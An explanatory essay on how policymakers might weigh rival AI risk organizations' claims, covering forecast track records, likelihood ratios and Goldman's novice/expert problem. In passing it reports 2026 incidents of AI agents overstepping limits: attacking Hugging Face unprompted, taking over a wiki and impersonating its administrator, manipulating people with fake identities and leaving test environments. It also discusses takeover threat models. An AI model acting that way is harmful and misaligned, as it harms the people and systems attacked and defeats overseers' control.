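# How much weight to give rival AI risk organizations when few of their predictions can be checked

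## Who makes claims about AI risk, and why is it hard to know whom to believe?

People who debate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) raise concerns ranging from economic disruption to the possibility that advanced systems cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes two kinds of catastrophic scenario. In one, a self-improving system ends up controlling people. In the other, a rogue state or other malicious actor uses AI to do mass harm. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted as early as 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers signed it, and the UN Secretary-General responded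 within two weeks with proposals for governing AI globally.

He presented the warning as the shared view of experts, but Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that it was not. Published estimates of the danger range from negligible to more than 50%. The people who produce these estimates work for organizations with different methods, funders and aims, and most of what they disagree about has not happened yet.

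### The organizations and their positions

The companies that build the most capable AI systems issue some of the best-known warnings about them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

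The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, regards catastrophe as very likely on the present course. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers use anything like current methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he has not added to his retirement account in that time.

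The AI Futures Project works mainly on forecasts. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario written with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. The group has since taken up policy too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development.

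Evaluators test AI systems and companies' safety practices. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on what AI can do unaided, how well automated monitors oversee AI behaviour, and the near-term risk that the industry loses control of its systems. Amodei named METR as the kind of outside group that companies should give employee-like access. Governments run institutes with a similar task, including the UK AI Security Institute, which published a report on an Anthropic model that manipulated people during a cybersecurity test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) includes this episode in its account of the year. Forecasting groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute collect probabilities from many people, often including superforecasters, who were highly accurate in past short-range forecasting tournaments.

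Sceptics also disagree with one another. Some doubt that AI will transform society at all. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) takes the narrower position that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, but that we need not worry about extinction by 2030. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing every human. He also thinks a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

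### Who has to weigh them

Legislators, regulators and foundations cannot wait for these people to agree. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) recounts that dozens of members of Congress were soon calling for action and that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence altogether. Regulators face a smaller version of the same choice whenever they decide which tests a company must run before releasing a model. Foundations decide which of the rival groups can afford to keep working. Two of the main ones are Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

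Mistakes in either direction could do serious harm. If MIRI is right, a legislature that settles for audits and risk reports will fail to prevent human extinction. If Marcus is right, a ban on superintelligence would give up medical and economic benefits to prevent something that was not coming soon, and years of attention would go to the wrong harms.

### Four kinds of claim

An organization usually makes several kinds of claim, some of which people can check now, some only later, and some never. Claims about what systems can do now are the easiest to check. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence for such a figure already exists, though the company holds much of it, and the wide range shows how hard the rate is to measure even with access.

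Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Anyone can check in January 2028 whether this has happened, provided people agree on what counts. The group has already graded some of its earlier predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. MIRI's forecast is harder to check because its wording is looser. MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" smarter-than-human AI within a year or two and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away, which leaves room for almost any date up to the 2040s. Amodei's warning in September 2026 falls between these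 two in how easily it can be checked. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could be capable of taking over the internet. That period ends in September 2027, but the absence of a takeover by then would not refute him, because he was describing what a swarm could do.

A risk estimate is a stated probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, sometimes by a given date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent, in a post that Marcus reproduces. Geoffrey Hinton, among the most cited scientists in the field, has at different times given estimates of 10 percent within 20 years and "more than 50%". Such estimates are hard to check, because nobody would survive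 extinction to score them and a safe decade would not prove a 10 percent estimate wrong. MIRI's central claim is also conditional. It concerns what would happen if someone built superintelligence with present methods, so it can't be tested unless someone does.

Policy advice also depends on values and guesses about politics, so someone who predicts timelines accurately may still give bad advice. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both think that dangerous systems are close, yet they recommend different things. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build the technology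 first, and that it can be built safely. The world will try at most one of these courses, so nobody will see how the other would have turned out.

More facts would narrow these disputes less than one might hope. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified the points at the root of disagreements about extinction risk. Assumptions about cause and effect made up 40 percent of them, forecasts 26 percent, and questions of fact 19 percent, although questions of fact made up 39 percent of the premises in the arguments. Fisher and Severini, reading the debate historically, trace much of the disagreement over whether AI will transform society to views about how technology develops over the long run, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

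### How far a claim should move an estimate

An organization's credibility weight is how much a decision-maker lets its claims change their own estimate. The weight can vary by subject, so a foundation might give METR's claims a lot of weight on what a model can do and very little on treaties. Epistemic deference goes further. It means adopting another's judgement because of who holds it, without having checked the reasons. According to Fisher and Severini, policy leaders have often treated the AI expert community this way.

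People usually decide how much to trust a source by its track record, which is how its past predictions compare with what happened. They can use it partly to check calibration, or how closely the source's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of a piece of evidence. It states how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks unaided. In odds, that is 1 to 9. An evaluator then reports that the model can. The legislator believes this evaluator would issue such a report 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, which gives a likelihood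 ratio of 4. The rule is to multiply:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

1/9 × 4 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent. If the same warning had come from a campaign group that would issue it 90 percent of the time whether or not the model had the ability, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the legislator would stay at 10 percent. The group may be sincere and right, but its warning isn't evidence, because the group was equally likely to issue it either way. For the same reason, reassurance from a company that always reassures shouldn't change the legislator's estimate.

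The arithmetic is simple, but the legislator needs a source for the 80 and the 20. Testing an evaluator's reports on many earlier models could supply them, but there is no such series of cases for claims about extinction.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a general version of this difficulty in *Experts* (2001). A novice who has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use as a check, faces two putative experts with conflicting views. Goldman asks whether the novice can be justified in trusting one over the other while remaining a novice. A juror listening to rival scientific witnesses is in this position, and so are most legislators who hear MIRI one day and Marcus the next. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two solutions, judging the issue and judging the people who testify about it. Goldman chooses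 the second because experts' training gives them an advantage that the novice cannot make up in time, and he lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge them.

Goldman begins with the experts' arguments. A novice can seldom verify the premises, many of which are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice may still learn something from how the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth delivery can give the same impression, and people can learn to speak that way through coaching.

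Agreement from other experts is his second kind of evidence, and it counts for less than the number who agree suggests. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. In the legislator's case, a second evaluator who ran separate tests and was just as reliable would raise the probability from 31 percent to 64 percent, while one who merely repeated the first report would leave it at 31 percent. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general.

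The third kind of evidence is how other experts appraise the experts, including the formal credentials they confer. Hinton has a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, which recognize his contributions to science. Marcus doubts that company researchers have broad expertise beyond the technical, and so disputes how much these awards can help anyone judge what will happen to societies that build superintelligence.

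Interests and biases are the fourth kind, and often the easiest for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. In the AI debate, people on several sides face accusations of bias. Ough reports that, according to critics, Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from alarm about AI because costly regulation would keep out new competitors. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was among those who voiced suspicion. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to spot, because every expert they might consult has it.

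The fifth is track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could judge the forecast, but on the day anyone there can check it by looking up. If someone is repeatedly right about questions too open for lucky guessing, a novice can conclude that they must know something others do not, without learning any astronomy. Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally have such records. They are even scarcer for AI risk, because the event in dispute is not one of a series. The five kinds of evidence therefore need to be examined separately, starting with track record, because some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked.

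## How well have forecasts of AI progress held up?

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI progress for several years, and the outcomes of many are now known. Most of these resolved predictions concern company revenue or benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Since 2022, progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters have been further off than AI specialists.

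### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, ranging from benchmark scores a few years ahead to the risk of human extinction. They deliberated in four stages, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast more accurately.

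By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the average probability each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth occurred in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

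| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate on AI, but across the full set of questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, though the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

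Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

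The institute also examined whether people who forecast the near future well hold a particular view of long-run risk. If they did, a policymaker could adopt the risk estimates of the most accurate participants. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This may be partly because participants' scores on the 38 questions differed so little that much of the ranking was due to luck, so a real connection would be hard to detect. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried participants, but it doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging risk.

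The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Definitions of AGI vary, but most require AI to match people across nearly all intellectual work. Superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

### Forecasts made in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks the same people questions about AI over three years. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters came from the top 2 percent of an earlier government-sponsored tournament, and the rest from a company that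 certifies accurate forecasters.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found in its first results that the vast majority of experts' forecasts fell far short of AI companies' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

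In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and several others with events over the previous 18 months. His article, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), used measures that included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. It also used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, here 80 percent.

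| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

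Revenue has not beaten every expectation, though. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion less than previously projected. Benchmark results have beaten forecasts more clearly. Todd had expected AI to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath only in 2030, but it came close more than three years early.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks that when a chief executive promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a good forecast. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

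He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old pace and the new. The faster trend continued. He also projected benchmark scores by adding percentage points when he should have multiplied. A system that goes from 2 to 4 percent has doubled its score, and steady progress of that kind takes a system at 10 percent to 20.

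Followers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, came much closer. In late 2024 and early 2025, the site asked them to predict AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was too high on a benchmark of software repairs (88 percent against an actual 81) and too low on one of cybersecurity tasks (62 against 82). The respondents were mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction above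 10 percent.

The same forecasters did worse outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, and the figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that it would raise this rating from "medium" to "high", and it did. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Their forecasts are therefore less useful to a policymaker who cares about weapons or public opinion than their benchmark results suggest.

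Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. Those who expected them later scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason the groups scored similarly is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. For example, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who argues that human-level AI is decades away, differ in large part over how closely benchmarks track progress towards it.

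### The surprise in mathematics

The largest recorded error concerns mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven of the most important problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years earlier, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

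Forecasters who answered closer to the event did somewhat better. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts about the Millennium problems in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He had thought that AI might learn to answer hard problems with known solutions well before it could produce new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

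Some people also expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of public forecasts, marks as false a forecast by Aidan McLau, who put a 60 percent chance on an OpenAI model solving a Millennium problem during 2025. If the September result holds, his forecast was about nine months too early, and the median researcher's forecast of 2054 was almost three decades too late. A tally of hits and misses would still count McLau's forecast as a miss and leave out the researchers' forecast, because 2054 has not come.

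Earlier surveys of this kind had also shown signs of instability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, describes a survey that asked researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. Their median answer was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. When the survey asked about the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. Changing the wording of the question moved the answer by 69 years, so a legislator should treat any single date from such a survey as a very rough guess.

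### The record of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has done more than most groups to let others check its work. *AI 2027* contains dated, numerical predictions, and the group has published two rounds of grades for them. The first found progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged.

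Some of the predictions behind that average were too slow and others too fast. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It predicted that AI would solve 85 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The authors consider their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they suspect the survey was a poor measure.

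The group also uses the grades to update its forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, compares events with the schedule in *AI 2027* and stretches the remaining schedule to match the actual pace. For example, a company would have AI that it valued more than all its human programmers by mid-2027 at 75 percent of the predicted pace, or by early 2028 at 60 percent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates for AGI both earlier and later. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows how the date by which each man thought there was a 50 percent chance of AGI has changed over the years.

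| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland shortened his timeline in 2022 partly because he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that surprised the XPT's participants. During 2025 both men lengthened their timelines. In April 2026 they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier because, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI had improved at coding faster than they expected over the previous few months. By November the group expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

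The main evidence for the November change was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI itself had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 percent in their own model, even with its most aggressive assumptions. They have not settled on why the model was wrong.

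The group has been open about revising its forecasts, as forecasters should when they learn something. But the revisions have been large, which is a reason to rely less on any one date. In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. A year later it was the end of 2030, and by November 2026 he and his colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2028. A government that planned around his median would have had to redo its plans twice in two years.

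Press reports made the revisions look larger than they were by confusing the mode, which is the single most likely year, with the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 percent over later years and never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the total doesn't pass 50 percent until then. This forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

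The year in *AI 2027*'s title is a mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. More than seven months later, in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining the difference. Several newspapers nevertheless compared the old mode with a new median and reported that the group had pushed back its predictions by more than it had. The same confusion can make the group's record look better or worse than it is. If AGI does not arrive in 2027, the scenario will have been wrong about the most likely year, but the group never said that AGI would probably arrive by then.

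### Problems with the scores

All these results rest on few independent observations. The XPT had four AI outcomes, and a reader might count them as four separate pieces of evidence that experts know more about AI than superforecasters do. The likelihood ratio shows how much depends on that. For each outcome, divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply:

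2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who began with even odds on which group's probabilities were the better guide would end up about 98 percent sure that the experts' were. But the same general improvement in language models probably raised all four results. If so, they are closer to a single surprise, with a ratio of about 2.5 (24.6 divided by 9.7), and the same person should be only about 72 percent sure.

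The benchmarks in the AI Digest's survey also rose together, and Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying capability may drive them all. The forecasts in Todd's table have the same weakness, because they cover one period in which AI improved quickly. Anyone who expected fast progress, for any reason, looks accurate on nearly every line. Earlier periods may not have favoured the same people. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the speed of progress.

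The data needed to judge forecasters will accumulate slowly. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. A forecaster can therefore build a record on next year's scores much more easily than on anything ten years away.

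Grading a different set of predictions can reverse the conclusion about how well forecasts have held up. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and it marked one correct, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, and Dario Amodei's prediction in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* also found that most of the predictions it evaluated had overestimated AI. Its author warns that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect impressive results. Marcus did well in that evaluation, having predicted that no single system would solve more than four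 of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

These tallies and Todd's scoring can both be right. The tallies count a prediction as wrong if the event has not happened by its date, while Todd measures how early or late the prediction was. Amodei's claim about code fails the first test but might pass the second if AI reached that level within 18 months. For a regulator deciding whether to prepare for a new capability, a forecast that is a year early matters less than one that is ten years late, but a one-year error matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to believe a company's promise for this summer.

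Many of the graders are judging their own forecasts. Todd reports his misses in detail, but he chose which of his forecasts to discuss. He also calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, relying on its authors' own grade. In their August update, those authors dropped some old predictions from the evaluation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. They disclosed this, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also admits that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views when they chose numbers for their forecasting model.

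Small decisions of this sort can determine whether the forecast looks on schedule or well behind. In the first round of grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo got a pace of 58 to 66 percent when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent over individual predictions. They preferred the lower figures. METR's time horizon had grown at almost exactly the pace of their April 2025 model, but at only two-thirds the pace of the mistaken curve they published with the scenario.

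An outside grader would help, but only where a forecast is definite enough to grade. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that the institute had presented the answers to one survey question incorrectly because of how it had framed the question, and the institute revised its report. Anthropic's best-known forecast needs more interpretation. In 2025 the company said it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes it for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner. The post's author had to write a more exact definition before he could estimate a probability, which he put at about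 6 percent. The deadline is now months away, and people who accept different definitions may grade the forecast differently.

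## What can a track record say about a catastrophe that has not happened?

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most. Whether this is a reason to discount superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk as well depends on what those estimates rest on. A record of forecasting benchmarks and revenue does not test the further premises needed to get from a capable AI system to a catastrophe: that the system will pursue goals its developers did not intend, that defences against it will fail, and that people will not respond in time.

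Two forecasters could both give superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, while one thinks it would then cause a catastrophe with 80 percent probability and the other with 1 percent. Their risk estimates would be 40 percent and 0.5 percent. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, separates the two questions in a similar way. It has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown", that start from roughly the same premises. Readers can't learn which ending is more likely by grading the scenario's early predictions.

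If a risk estimate depended on a forecast of AI progress, an error in the forecast is a reason to revise the estimate. Someone who thought the risk was low because superintelligence seemed a century away ought to raise their estimate after the unexpectedly fast progress since 2022. Someone who expected both fast progress and strong defences doesn't have that reason to raise theirs. This may help explain why forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their risk estimates in the XPT.

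*Why They Disagree* compares two computer scientists interviewed on Lex Fridman's podcast, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. They agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

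Across the podcast's debates about AI, speakers stated 95 percent of their forecasts outright but left about a third of their causal claims unspoken. Unspoken claims are much harder to score than stated forecasts.

### What quiet years can show

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure, which anyone with the same records could check, with AI researchers' probabilities of doom. Those can't be checked the same way, because nobody has records of many civilizations that built superintelligence. But each year without an AI catastrophe is a kind of observation, and we can calculate how much such years should count.

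Say one organization puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent. If the risk stays constant, the probability of five quiet years is:

First organization: 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

Second organization: 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

Likelihood ratio: 0.904 / 0.995 ≈ 0.91

Suppose a legislator began by giving each organization a 50 percent chance of being right. After five years without a catastrophe, the legislator would be about 48 percent confident in the first organization, which is almost no change. The drop would be larger if that organization had claimed a much higher risk.

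| First organization's yearly risk | Probability of five quiet years | Likelihood ratio, compared with 0.1% a year | Quiet years needed for odds of 10 to 1 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.904 | 0.91 | about 120 |
| 10% | 0.590 | 0.59 | about 22 |
| 30% | 0.168 | 0.17 | 6 or 7 |

If a forecast puts the risk at 30 percent a year, five quiet years would cut the legislator's confidence in it from 50 percent to about 14 percent. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is much harder to test, because 10 percent spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year. Nate Soares's better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left works out at nearly 7 percent a year, and five quiet years would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.71 against it.

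A forecast of certain doom by a fixed date can be proved wrong when the date passes. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reports that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. That failed forecast is a good reason to distrust his dates and his confidence, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone can control superintelligence. The reviewer concedes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

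The reviewer also lists Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, among the predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong. But programmers had spent years fixing the fault. When people act on a warning, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't by itself show whether the warning was exaggerated.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. MIRI's warning applies only once someone builds superintelligence, and until then MIRI and the sceptics both expect humanity to survive. An organization might put the risk at zero until AI surpasses people at everything, and at 50 percent a year after that. If AI stays below that level for five years, this organization would have given five years without a catastrophe a probability of 1, while the organization that says 0.1 percent a year would have given them 0.995. The evidence very slightly favours the more alarmed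 organization. Years without a catastrophe count against people who said that superintelligence would have arrived by now, but they don't test what MIRI says would happen once it is built.

The record is also biased because anyone who looks back will find only years that humanity survived, however large the danger was. A catastrophe in any one year would favour the 2 percent estimate over the 0.1 percent estimate by 20 to 1, but people could use that evidence only if some of them survived.

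### The 2026 incidents

To distinguish between the rival views, evidence must arrive before any catastrophe and be more likely under one view than another. The best candidates so far are the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents left their test environments. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major ones by early September. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to exchange messages and impersonated its administrator. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, agents created fake human identities to manipulate people. The third was the attack on Hugging Face.

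Forecasters had largely foreseen that leading models could carry out such an attack. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, explains that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect this. But tests of hacking skill don't measure whether models would attack without being asked.

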